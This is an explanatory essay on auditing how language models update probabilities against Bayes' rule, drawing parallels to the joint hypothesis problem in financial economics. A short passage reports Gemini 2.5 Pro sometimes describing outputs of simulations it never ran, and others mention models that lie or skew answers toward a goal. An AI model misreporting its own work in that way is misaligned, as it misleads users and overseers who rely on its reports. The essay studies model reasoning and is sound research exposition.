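# Telling flawed reasoning from flawed world models in an AI's belief updates

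## What an audit of belief updates measures

An audit of belief updates tests how well a language model revises its estimates as information comes in, as it must when advising doctors, forecasting elections or planning laboratory work. The auditor asks the model how probable a claim is, gives it a piece of evidence, asks again, and compares the change with the one that correct reasoning would have produced. Auditors nearly always use Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a probability, as the standard of correct reasoning. A model can look stubborn or gullible, depending on whether it changes its estimate by less or more than the rule requires.

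To make this comparison, the auditor has to assume the model's inputs to Bayes' rule, which are a starting belief and a view of how the evidence came about. Different inputs give different correct answers, so if the model's own inputs were different, the auditor will mistake sound reasoning for an error and occasionally miss a real error. When a prediction depends on two hypotheses, its failure doesn't show which one is wrong. Economists ran into this when testing whether markets are efficient and named it the joint hypothesis problem.

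### Bayes' rule and what goes into it

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The last fraction comes from the *prior*, the probability the agent gives the claim before seeing the evidence. The fraction before it is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The agent gets this ratio from its *signal model*, its beliefs about how evidence arises. The prior and the signal model together make up the agent's *world model*. The *updating rule* is the procedure that turns a world model and an observation into a new belief (the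 *posterior*), and Bayes' rule is the standard one.

The multiplication does not check whether the world model is correct. Someone convinced that a forecaster always predicts the opposite of what happens should expect dry weather after hearing "rain", and that update would be flawless. The signal model also covers how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Two newspapers that confirm a story count as two pieces of evidence if each did its own reporting, but as little more than one if both copied the same agency. Two careful readers with different assumptions about how newspapers get their stories should therefore finish the same two articles with different beliefs.

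### What counts as the model's belief

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but auditors mostly sidestep the question. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring how far models bend to a user's opinion, uses "belief" for the probability a model gives when asked, and treats that number as a behavioural commitment regardless of what underlies it. The researchers ask the model for its prior, its posterior, and the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. They can then apply Bayes' rule to the model's own numbers to calculate what its posterior should be.

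An audit can also measure a model's credence, or strength of belief, without asking the model to state a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of assent by the total probability of assent or dissent. If "yes" gets 0.12, "no" gets 0.48 and evasive replies get the rest, the model's credence in p is 0.12 / 0.60, or 0.2. They concede that this definition fails for a model that has learned to lie.

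Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the probability a model reports predicts its other answers. They asked each model sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they inferred a single hidden degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. This worked well with the most capable models, and a single plainly reported probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. Weak models' reports achieved much less. An auditor of a strong model can therefore take the reported probability fairly seriously.

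A model's stated probability still depends on the conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, differences in the preceding reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether models' probabilities for related events obey basic axioms, such as that the probabilities of an exhaustive set of outcomes add up to one. Violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and axiom when each question was asked in its own chat. When all the questions were asked in one chat, the rates fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. An auditor who collects the prior in one chat and the posterior in another is therefore partly measuring differences between the chats. *Rethinking Uncertainty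 Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring model confidence, makes the general point that when a method samples a model's answers, an apparent incoherence may be in the model's credence or in outputs that fail to reflect it.

Even a stable estimate of a rate doesn't show how far new evidence should move it. An observer who began with no view of a coin would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% after either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. One more head would raise that to 60% in the first case and 51% in the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence models' predictions are worth in this sense. Across nine models, a written-out record of 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 new observations, and a summary of the same counts carried the weight of 9 to 151. An ideal observer would treat the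 record and the summary as the same evidence. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the text, both forms carried the weight of 58 to 67 observations. Two models, or one model on two occasions, can therefore report the same prior and still be right to react differently to new evidence, because the report gives only the prior's average and omits its spread.

### From 20% to 30%

Suppose a model assigns a claim a 20% probability, then reads a report that the claim is true. The source is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so the report is four times as likely if the claim is true (80%) as if it is false (20%). The auditor multiplies the prior odds of 1/4 by 4 to get even odds, so the model should move to 50%, but it moves only to 30%.

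A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3/7. The model behaved as though the report multiplied its odds by about 1.71, whereas the auditor used a factor of 4. At least three explanations fit the model's update exactly.

The model may *underweight evidence*. In that case, its prior and its view of the source match the auditor's, and the fault is in its updating rule. It updates as if the likelihood ratio were 4 to the power 0.39, or about 1.71, instead of 4. In logarithms, where Bayes' rule adds instead of multiplying, this gives the report about 39% of its proper weight.

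Or the model may *distrust the source*. Suppose it gives a 44% chance that the source is as good as advertised and otherwise treats the report as a coin flip. Economists also describe partial trust in human subjects this way. The model then expects the source to confirm a true claim about 63% of the time and a false one about 37% of the time, so the ratio is again 1.71. Bayes' rule, applied correctly to these rates, gives 30%.

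The model may instead have had a *low prior* all along. From a working prior of about 10% (odds of 3 to 28), a likelihood ratio of 4 applied in full also gives odds of 3 to 7. The stated 20% might have been a hasty first answer, while the reply after the report drew on more reasoning about the claim. A great many mixtures of the three explanations also fit.

Researchers who want to describe departures from Bayes' rule without yet explaining them often put an exponent on each input:

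$$P(H\mid E)\;\propto\;P(H)^{a}\,P(E\mid H)^{b}$$

The proportionality sign means that the two sides are equal up to a scaling factor, which makes the probabilities add to one. Bayes' rule sets both a and b to 1. An agent with b below 1 infers too little from the evidence, and one with b above 1 infers too much. With a below 1, the agent treats its prior as less informative than it is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and an example is a patient who tests positive for a rare disease and forgets how rare it is. With a above 1, the agent gives its prior too much weight. Experimenters estimate a and b from many updates in which they control the prior and the evidence.

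A single update cannot determine both a and b. In the example, the prior odds (1/4) and the likelihood ratio (4) are reciprocals, so the answer depends only on the difference between a and b, and every pair in which a exceeds b by 0.61 yields 30%. One such pair is a = 1 and b = 0.39, where the model underweights the evidence. Another is a = 1.61 and b = 1, where the model gives the evidence its full weight and overweights its prior. With these numbers, a model with a and b both at 0.5 would give the correct answer of 50% and pass the audit, although it underweights both the prior and the evidence.

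The choice of score can also hide errors in a model's updates. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between the updates a model should make and the updates it makes. The coefficient rises with model size. But correlation ignores scale, so if updates are measured in log-odds, a model that counted every piece of evidence at 39% of its weight would score perfectly.

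A weight below 1 is also not always an error. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, derives the formula from an agent that trades off staying close to its prior against fitting the data. If the agent gives both aims equal importance, it follows Bayes' rule. If it gives less importance to fitting the data, a = 1 and b is below 1. Some statisticians recommend this weighting to people who suspect that their signal model is *misspecified*, meaning that it differs from the process that produces the evidence. A statistician might therefore consider the 39% prudent, though a behavioural economist would call it a bias. This makes the underweighting story harder to distinguish from the distrust story, since an agent unsure of its sources could reasonably discount all evidence instead of working out which sources are reliable.

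### Two senses of "rational"

Whether the 30% is irrational depends on whether "rational" means updating properly from one's own beliefs, accurate or not, or having beliefs that fit the world. The low-prior model updates properly, but its 10% prior does not fit the world if one in five claims of this kind is true. The distrustful model also updates properly, and its beliefs may fit the world better than the auditor's if the 80% is only what the source claims about itself. The underweighting model can have an accurate prior and an accurate view of the source and still reach the wrong probability.

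Atwell and colleagues state explicitly that their measure concerns only whether a model is consistent with its own beliefs, which need not be accurate. A model can therefore pass with implausible beliefs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares models' reported posteriors with posteriors computed from their own priors and likelihoods. In one of its studies, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, which happens when a model assigns the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty from almost any prior, so a model that reports certainty is consistent. A consistency check doesn't test whether the evidence really was impossible under that hypothesis.

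Filbry and colleagues note that a posterior can be rational only relative to a prior, and they designed two tests around this. The first is the game of Twenty Questions, where the reference answer comes from the model's own estimates of how probable each reply would be for each animal. The second is an invented world of protein classes, where the model is given the prior and every relevant probability, so the correct posterior can be calculated. Models did badly on both tests without a reasoning step, but with one, the recent open models came very close to the exact posterior in the simpler protein worlds, and the best of them stayed mostly consistent over ten questions of the game. In harder worlds, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code. Without code, it set the problem up correctly but then made mistakes, sometimes reporting the output of simulations it had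 never run.

These results are weak evidence about the 30%. A reasoning model that calculates this well when given the inputs is less likely to have made an arithmetic error, so a strange world model becomes the more likely explanation. But in ordinary use the model isn't given the inputs, and even if it can apply Bayes' rule to a well-posed problem, it may not do so when it reads a news report.

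### Why the diagnosis matters

The three explanations predict the same response to the first report but different responses to other evidence. The table shows what each predicts the model would believe in two further cases. In one, the same source gives a second, independent report that agrees with the first. In the other, the model starts afresh and receives one report from an instrument that is right 95% of the time and that it has no reason to doubt.

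| | After a second agreeing report | After one report from the instrument instead |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor expects | 80% | 83% |
| Underweights evidence | 42% | 44% |
| Distrusts the source | 40% | 83% |
| Low prior | 63% | 67% |

The underweighting model will update slowly everywhere, even in emergencies with excellent instruments. The distrustful model will update slowly on reports from this source and perhaps others like it. The low-prior model will be wrong about this kind of claim until enough evidence accumulates to outweigh the error. More observations therefore help to tell the three apart, but each new column adds assumptions. The 40% figure assumes that the distrustful model doubts the source as a whole, so a second agreeing report also restores some trust. If the model instead thinks each report might independently be noise, the figure is 42%, which again matches the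 underweighting model.

The remedies also differ. A model that distrusts a source should be given the source's track record, or left alone if its distrust is justified. A model with a low prior needs better base rates. Atwell and colleagues correct priors against known outcomes. They expected that correcting only the prior would not be enough and could make a model less consistent, because the old posterior would no longer follow from the new prior. So they multiply the posterior's odds by the same factor as the prior's odds. For example, if a prior is corrected from 20% to 10%, a posterior of 30% falls to 16%. This leaves the update unchanged, so it doesn't correct a model that underweights evidence.

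Training is the natural remedy for a faulty updating rule, but even after training, a model's beliefs and its use of them can both be at fault. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of one model on a task of recommending flights to a user whose preferences it had to infer. One copy was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, the other on the flights that users preferred. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. Transplanting the first copy's internal beliefs into the second raised the second's score, but not to the first's level, which indicates that the second copy both had worse beliefs and made worse use of them.

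Two faults can also cancel each other out. Among models that updated too little, Atwell and colleagues found that a user's stated opinion usually pushed the answer closer to what Bayes' rule required, because agreeing with the user happened to move it in the right direction. An audit of the final number alone would have counted this as an improvement.

Correcting the wrong fault does damage. Suppose a developer sees the 30%, concludes that the model underweights evidence, and trains it to amplify all evidence until it reaches the expected 50%. If the real cause was distrust of that one source, the model will now go from 20% to 99.8% on a single report from the 95% instrument. The correct answer is 83%, which the model had been giving before the training.

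## The joint hypothesis problem in tests of market efficiency

Financial economists have faced the same difficulty as the auditor for more than fifty years, but with share prices instead of reported probabilities. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price should change when investors learn something about those profits. If the price changes by a surprising amount, either investors misused the news or the economist was wrong about what the price should have been.

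### What an efficient market is

*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Competition is the usual reason to expect this. Suppose a drug company announces a successful trial that makes its shares worth $120 instead of $100. Anyone who can still buy at $100 makes an easy profit, so traders bid the price up until that profit is gone. After that, knowing about the trial doesn't help anyone predict the next price change. Efficiency in this sense is only about information. Cochrane and Moskowitz point out in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* that an efficient market can still crash, so long as nobody could have predicted the crash.

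Fama also saw that this definition has no testable implications by itself. Suppose a share costs $100 and the available information implies that it will be worth $108 on average in a year. If investors require a return of 8% a year for a share this risky, $100 is the right price. If they would accept 5%, the share should cost about $103 and the market has underpriced it. The economist therefore needs a *pricing model*, a theory of what return investors require on each asset, usually based on its risk. Fama called an assumption of this kind "the unavoidable price one must pay" for a theory that data can test.

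### The test as an equation

Let r be the return a share goes on to earn, ρ the return investors really require, and m the return that the economist's pricing model gives for ρ. Let Φ be the available information, and E(r | Φ) the best forecast of r that anyone could make from it. The economist observes r and computes m, and the difference between them, the *abnormal return*, has three parts:

$$r-m=\underbrace{r-E(r\mid\Phi)}_{\text{news}}+\underbrace{E(r\mid\Phi)-\rho}_{\text{mispricing}}+\underbrace{\rho-m}_{\text{error in the pricing model}}$$

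News averages out to zero over many shares and years, because a best forecast is not consistently too high or too low. Under the efficiency hypothesis, the mispricing term is zero, and under the hypothesis that the pricing model is correct, the last term is zero. If the average abnormal return is not zero, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but return data show only the sum of the two errors. In the example above, an economist whose model gives 5% will find an abnormal return of three percentage points whether the market underpriced the share or investors required 8%. The two errors can also cancel, in which case the test does not detect the mispricing.

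Two decades later, Fama (1991) wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets: II* that "market efficiency per se is not testable." He considered the joint hypothesis problem a more serious obstacle than uncertainty about the costs of trading and gathering information.

### Small and cheap companies

In the 1970s the standard pricing model was the capital asset pricing model, or CAPM, which Sharpe, Lintner and Black had developed. Its starting point is that investors can protect themselves against one company's bad luck by holding many companies. They can't avoid the risk that everything falls at once, so that is the risk they want payment for. A share's *beta* measures its exposure: a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to move 1.5% when the market moves 1%. The required return is

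$$E(r_i)=r_f+\beta_i\,[E(r_m)-r_f]$$

where r_f is the return on a safe asset and r_m the return on the market. If the safe asset pays 3% and the market is expected to return 8%, a share with a beta of 1.5 should return 10.5% on average. Nothing else about the company should matter.

From the late 1970s, researchers found that returns depended on more than beta. In the studies that Fama reviews, shares in small companies returned more than their betas justified, as did shares priced low relative to the company's earnings or book value.

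Mispricing could explain this. DeBondt and Thaler found that the shares with the worst returns over three to five years tended to do well afterwards, and argued that investors overreact to bad news. But the CAPM could also be missing a risk. Many small, cheap companies are in trouble, and Chan and Chen argued that investors want extra return for holding firms that might not survive a downturn. Ball had made a more general argument in 1978. If two companies have the same earnings but one is riskier in a way the model overlooks, investors will pay less for the riskier one, which will then look cheap and earn more on average. Cheapness can therefore be a sign of any risk the model omits, but it can also mean that investors have underpriced the share by mistake.

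Most economists blamed the CAPM because small companies kept earning high returns long after they had become small. Fama reports this reasoning but concedes that the tests can't distinguish a flawed model from persistent mispricing.

Later data didn't settle the question. From 1941 to 1981, a portfolio of the smallest listed companies returned 1.48% a month, against 0.96% for the S&P 500 index of large companies. The whole advantage came in January, which is hard to explain by risk. From 1982 to 1990, the small companies did worse, returning 0.60% a month against 1.39% for the index. When an anomaly fades like this, traders may have learned of a real pricing mistake and corrected it, or the anomaly may have been a fluke that researchers found by repeatedly searching the same records.

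A faulty pricing model can also make an efficient market look inefficient. In 1974 Jaffe reported that outsiders could profit by copying the trades of company insiders up to eight months after those trades became public. Seyhun could not confirm this in 1986 and traced Jaffe's result to his use of the CAPM. Insiders buy relatively more in small companies and sell relatively more in large ones, so outsiders who copied them earned the extra return on small companies that the CAPM fails to predict.

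### Roll's critique

Roll (1977), in *A Critique of the Asset Pricing Theory's Tests*, argued that nobody had properly tested the CAPM. Beta measures how a share moves with "the market", which in the theory means all invested wealth, including untraded assets such as people's future earning power. Researchers can't observe that portfolio, so they use a share index instead.

The choice of index can determine the result. A portfolio is *mean-variance efficient* if no other portfolio with the same variability had a higher average return. (This is unrelated to efficiency in Fama's sense.) Roll showed that average returns are an exact linear function of beta if and only if the researcher measures beta against such a portfolio. Every set of past returns contains some of these portfolios, whatever process produced the returns. A researcher who happens to choose one as the index will therefore confirm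 the CAPM even if it is false, while choosing a slightly different index may lead to rejecting the CAPM even if it is true.

Roll reexamined the data that Black, Jensen and Scholes had used to reject one version of the CAPM. He found a portfolio in the data that supported that version perfectly and had a correlation of 0.895 with their index. Roll admitted that this portfolio might not credibly represent the market, since it might not hold a positive amount of every asset. Stambaugh later tried several stand-ins for the market and found that the results hardly depended on the choice. Fama concluded that Roll's criticism was too strong, but added that "this issue can never be entirely resolved."

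### Shiller's variance bound

The size and value effects are about why some shares earn more than others. In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, Shiller (1981) asked whether the market as a whole moves too much.

Dividends are the payments a company makes to its shareholders. In the model Shiller tested, a share's price is the best available forecast of the value of all its future dividends, with later payments discounted at a constant rate. With hindsight, an economist can calculate what the price would have been if investors had known every dividend in advance. Call this perfect-foresight price p\* and the actual price p. The model states that

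$$p_t=E_t(p^*_t)$$

The forecast error is u = p\* − p. If p is the best forecast, this error can't be correlated with p. Otherwise, if dividends tended to disappoint after high prices, investors could have improved their forecasts by lowering the high ones. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so

$$\operatorname{var}(p^*)=\operatorname{var}(p)+\operatorname{var}(u)\;\ge\;\operatorname{var}(p)$$

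Suppose p\* is either 80 or 120 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 400. Investors who know nothing more will always pay 100, so the price has no variance. With a tip that is right three times in four, they will pay 90 or 110, and the variance is 100. With perfect information, they will pay exactly p\*, and the variance is 400. A rational price can't vary more than the value it forecasts, however much investors know.

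Shiller adjusted prices and dividends for inflation and long-run growth, then compared the standard deviation of the actual price with that of the perfect-foresight price. The two figures were 50.1 and 9.0 for the S&P index from 1871 to 1979, and 355.9 and 26.8 for the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979. Shiller concluded that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain. The perfect-foresight price is smooth because it averages dividends over decades, and even in the Great Depression dividends were far below their trend for only a few years.

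Some critics attacked the statistics. Marsh and Merton objected that Shiller had treated dividends as fluctuating around a fixed growth path. If dividends wander without returning to a path, the variances in the bound are not properly defined. Flavin and Kleidon argued that the test tends to find too much volatility in small samples. West (1986) responded in *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility* with a bound on unexpected price changes that avoids both problems, and US prices still exceeded it by a factor of four to twenty. Anghel and Caraiani repeated Shiller's exercise on data from 1963 to 2018 in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* and found that excess volatility was smaller but still strong.

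The more damaging reply concerned the assumption of a constant discount rate, which West had kept. The discount rate is the return investors require, and a small change in it moves prices a lot. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who require 5%, and $125 to investors who require 4%. Its price can therefore rise by a quarter without any news about dividends.

Shiller had anticipated this reply and conceded that if discount rates can vary without restriction, some series of rates will fit any prices. So he calculated that to explain the S&P data, the required real return would have had to range from about −4% to 13.5%, which he considered far too wide. He also noted that investors might have reasonably feared disasters that never happened, and that no statistical test could evaluate this possibility. Investors who were still learning how dividends behave could also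 have produced volatile prices without misusing any information.

Cochrane (1991), in *Volatility tests and efficient markets*, showed that Shiller's finding that prices are too volatile means much the same as the earlier finding that returns are predictable. When a share's price is high relative to its dividends, either dividends will grow, or later returns will be low, or the price will go on rising relative to dividends forever. This is close to arithmetic, so if high prices don't predict higher dividends, they must predict one of the other two. Cochrane (2011), in *Presidential Address*, used data from 1947 to 2009 and a fifteen-year horizon, and found that later returns accounted for essentially all of the variation in the ratio of dividends to prices, and dividend growth for essentially none. Returns could be predictable because investors reasonably require higher returns in bad times,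 or because they swing between gloom and enthusiasm.

Fama reached the same verdict. He agreed that volatility tests show that expected returns vary over time, but found them "no help on the central issue" of whether the variation is rational. *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2022) later used option prices to replace the assumption of a constant discount rate with a weaker assumption about attitudes to risk.

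### The same problem in reverse

Testing the pricing model requires assuming efficiency. Most researchers who tested the CAPM did not think of themselves as studying efficiency, but, as Fama observed, they all assumed it in their work. If investors had misjudged the prospects of small companies, the CAPM would have failed their tests even if it were correct.

The symmetry is easiest to see in the modern form of the pricing equation, which Cochrane and Moskowitz use. In a simplified notation,

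$$p=\sum_s \pi(s)\,\Lambda(s)\,x(s)$$

Here s is a possible future, x(s) is what the asset pays in that future, π(s) is its probability, and Λ(s) is the value investors place today on a dollar received then. Efficiency is a claim about π, and the pricing model supplies Λ. Suppose a contract pays $100 if there is a recession and costs $30. Investors may think a recession is 30% likely and value a dollar at $1 in good times and bad. Or they may think it is 20% likely and value a dollar in a recession at $1.50, because they will need it more then. The price depends only on the product of π and Λ, so we can't infer either from the price alone. The exception is when prices allow a riskless profit with no outlay, because no choice of Λ can justify them.

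Philosophers know the general point as the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Scientists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, conditions and background theory, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but that planet didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

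A test of market efficiency involves more than two hypotheses. Roll added the choice of index. The working paper *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices* adds the economist's assumptions about how a rational investor makes forecasts. Without those assumptions, the paper finds that news moved prices much as the present-value model implies, which suggests that Shiller may have rejected a theory of forecasting rather than the present-value model itself.

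### Is efficiency worth testing?

Cochrane thought that neither side in the argument would ever have scientific evidence that the other was wrong, because nobody can perfectly measure investors' opportunities or moods. For example, Fama noted in his review that the variables that predict returns on shares also predict returns on corporate bonds, and that predicted returns are high when the economy has been weak. He took this as a sign that investors are rational and require higher returns in hard times. But he admitted that a believer in bubbles could reply that bubbles spread between markets and follow the economy. If each share's returns had varied separately instead, a defender of efficiency could have replied that each company's risks vary separately.

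Fama still considered the research a success. It had uncovered the size effect, the value effect and the predictability of returns, and economists largely agreed on these facts while disagreeing about what they implied for efficiency. Researchers noticed the anomalies only because the CAPM had given them a sharp prediction to compare with the data. Cochrane and Moskowitz go further and credit the joint hypothesis problem itself with organising the field. In their view, anyone who calls a price irrational should at least say which pricing models are plausible and check that none of them can produce the anomaly. Shiller attempted this when he calculated the required range of discount rates.

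But when researchers are free to revise the pricing model, they can propose many different risks to explain returns, and with enough candidates, some will fit past returns by chance. By 2011, Cochrane was describing "a zoo of new factors" that had taken the CAPM's place.

The problem is also less serious in some tests, such as *event studies*, which measure how prices respond to an announcement. In the three days around a takeover bid, the target company's shares rise by more than 15% on average, while a normal return is about 0.04% a day. Even a pricing model that was wrong by a factor of ten would change the result by only about one percentage point. Fama called these studies the cleanest evidence on efficiency, and most of them support it. The problem is worse when prices drift for months after the news, because a small error in the assumed daily return adds up. Event studies also measure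 average responses, so overreaction to some announcements can hide underreaction to others.

Fama's defence is convincing if the aim is to describe how returns behave, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to fix the cause of a problem, as an AI developer does.

### From markets to AI audits

The parts of a market test correspond roughly to the parts of an audit:

| Test of a market | Audit of a language model |
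|---|---|
| Share price | Reported probability |
| Information available to investors | Evidence given to the model |
| Efficiency | A correct updating rule |
| Pricing model | The world model that the auditor assumes |
| Share index used in place of all wealth | Stated prior used in place of the model's working prior |
| Abnormal return | Gap between the actual and the expected update |

In the earlier example, where a model moved from 20% to 30% instead of to 50%, distrust of the source is like a missing risk factor, because adding it makes the anomaly disappear.

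An auditor can borrow Shiller's method and ask how extreme an assumption would be needed to excuse the model's update. An update to 30% needs only a reasonable amount of distrust, with the model treating the source as right about 63% of the time instead of 80%. To justify moving only to 21%, the model would have to believe that the source is right less than 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance. If the source has a long, public record of accuracy, a faulty updating rule is a better explanation for the 21% than distrust.

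The correspondence is loose in several places, most importantly because efficiency requires investors to have accurate probabilities, given the available information, as well as a correct updating rule. If investors applied Bayes' rule flawlessly to a false picture of how companies grow, their market would be inefficient, whereas an auditor would attribute the same fault in an AI to its world model. The pricing model mainly adds investors' attitude to risk, which is a preference. A reported probability shouldn't depend on preferences, although a model with a goal might skew its answers to serve that goal.

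Language models also lack the competition found in financial markets. Traders can profit by correcting a mispriced share, so economists have some reason to suspect their pricing model when an anomaly lasts for decades. Nobody trades against a language model's probabilities, so an odd pattern of updating can last as long as the model is in use.

The auditor is better off in another respect, because an auditor can restart the model, change one sentence about the source, and ask again. Shiller had a single series of American dividends, beginning in 1871, and couldn't test how investors would have priced shares if they had started with different beliefs.

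## When any change of belief can be called rational

Suppose an auditor could rerun an AI agent at will and read its beliefs without error before and after every piece of evidence. Economic theorists have worked out when a pattern in those beliefs would prove that the agent wasn't following Bayes' rule, whatever it believed about the world. The answer depends almost entirely on what the auditor assumes about the agent's signal model. If the auditor assumes the agent understands its evidence perfectly, many patterns would be proof. If the agent may believe anything about its evidence, almost none would be, because a theorist can nearly always *rationalise* the belief change, which means finding a world model from which it follows by Bayes' rule.

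### When the agent understands its evidence

Take the earlier claim, with a prior of 20% and a source that is right 80% of the time. Among a hundred such claims, the source will confirm 32: 16 of the 20 true ones and, by mistake, 16 of the 80 false ones. An agent that knows all this moves to 50% after a confirmation and to about 6% after a denial. Its average posterior equals its prior:

$$0.32\times 0.50+0.68\times 0.059\approx 0.20$$

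An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today, so its expected posterior must equal its prior. If its signal model is also correct, its actual posteriors will average to the prior too, a property economists call *Bayes plausibility*. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, credits Aumann and Maschler, and later Kamenica and Gentzkow, with showing that a correct signal model places no other restriction on the distribution of posteriors. For any distribution that averages to the prior, some kind of evidence would produce it in a Bayesian agent.

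Auditors can build tests on this property without knowing what the evidence was, but they have to average over many claims, one in five of which is true. If an auditor reruns a single true claim, the source will confirm it 80% of the time, and even a flawless agent will end up with 41% confidence in it on average.

### When the agent knows only what could happen

If an agent knows which signals can occur but is wrong about how often they occur, its posteriors no longer have to average out to the prior. Shmaya and Yariv (2016) proved in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* that the prior then only has to lie within the range of the posteriors. For a yes-or-no claim, if any signal would change the agent's belief, some possible signals must raise it and others must lower it.

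For example, an agent might start at 50%, then rise to 90% nine times in ten and fall to 40% the rest of the time. Its average posterior is 85%, far above its prior. But its updates are still Bayesian if it expected to fall to 40% four times in five, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. It would then simply have risen more often than it expected.

Many of the biases that psychologists describe pass this weaker test. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, asked when a biased updating rule gives the same answers as Bayes' rule with a false signal model. Standard versions of overreaction and confirmation bias do. Base-rate neglect can fail. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of a disease and takes a weak test, which doubles the odds if positive and halves them if negative. A patient who gives the prior only half its proper weight (an exponent of 0.5) ends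 up at 31% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one. Both are above 5%, so they cannot average to the prior, as Bayes' rule requires, whatever the patient believes about how often the test comes back positive. But Bohren and Hauser point out that such a rule passes if the distorted prior was the agent's real one. A patient who thought all along that the chance was 19%, and who reads the test correctly, ends up at the same two probabilities.

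Shmaya and Yariv describe data from laboratory experiments on people as a joint test of the theory of updating and of the subjects' own conjectures about the experiment. If those conjectures are unrestricted, "anything goes", meaning that standard updating can account for any behaviour, including apparent overconfidence and stubbornness. The theory becomes testable when the experiment's design limits what subjects can reasonably suppose, for instance by generating the information during the experiment. Someone who watches the experimenter draw a ball from an urn can suppose little about why that ball was drawn, while someone who receives a card with a colour printed on it can suppose more. A language model is usually in the position of the person with the card, because everything reaches it as text, including the assurance that the draw was random.

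### When the agent may believe anything

Molavi removed the remaining restriction by letting the agent also expect signals that never occur. Suppose a thousand people start out 50% confident in a claim. Each receives some information, and all end up at 90%, whatever they heard. They seem to believe what they want to believe. They violate Bayes plausibility, and they also fail Shmaya and Yariv's condition, because 50% is outside the range of their final beliefs, which contains only 90%.

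Molavi's construction rescues them by adding a signal that nobody received. To find its probability, divide the average posterior by the prior for each possible answer, and call the largest ratio c. The ratio for "true" is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and for "false" it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so c is 1.8. The agent gives the signals that really occur a combined probability of 1/c, or 56%, and gives the unseen signal the other 44%. Its belief after the unseen signal, x, is whatever makes the average come out right:

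$$0.5=0.556\times 0.9+0.444\times x,\qquad x=0$$

So these people are Bayesians if they thought they had a 44% chance of learning something that would have made them certain the claim was false, and grew more confident because they didn't learn it. The probability must be at least 44%, but it can be higher. If c is 3, for instance, the unseen signal has a probability of two thirds and would have lowered their belief only to 30%.

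Suppose a building has even odds of being on fire, and its alarm sounds in eight fires out of nine and never at other times. Anyone who hears no alarm should raise their confidence that there is no fire from 50% to 90%. If a thousand people work in this building and all make that update, and there is no fire, they may be right about the alarm. Their world model is seriously in doubt only if each of them works in a different building, half of the buildings are burning, and nobody hears an alarm.

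Molavi proved that the trick can reconcile any distribution of posteriors with Bayes' rule if the question has finitely many possible answers and the prior gives each of them some probability. In one of the paper's examples, a quarter of the agents go from 50% to 80% and the rest become certain. No mixture of 80% and 100% averages 50%, but the agents are Bayesian if they had assigned a 43.75% probability to a signal that would have convinced them of the opposite.

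Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, states the condition more intuitively. The prior has to contain "a grain" of the average posterior, meaning that it is a mixture of the average posterior and something else, as 50% was a mixture of 90% and 0%. The paper also extends the result to questions with infinitely many answers between fixed limits, such as a party's share of the vote.

### What evidence can still refute

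Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so an agent that gives an answer zero probability can never come to believe it. A model that moves from 0% to 5%, or from 100% to 95%, has therefore broken the rule, whatever it thought about its evidence. The auditor has to know that the reported 0% or 100% was exact. If the model rounded 0.3% down to 0%, a later report of 5% is an ordinary response to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 17.

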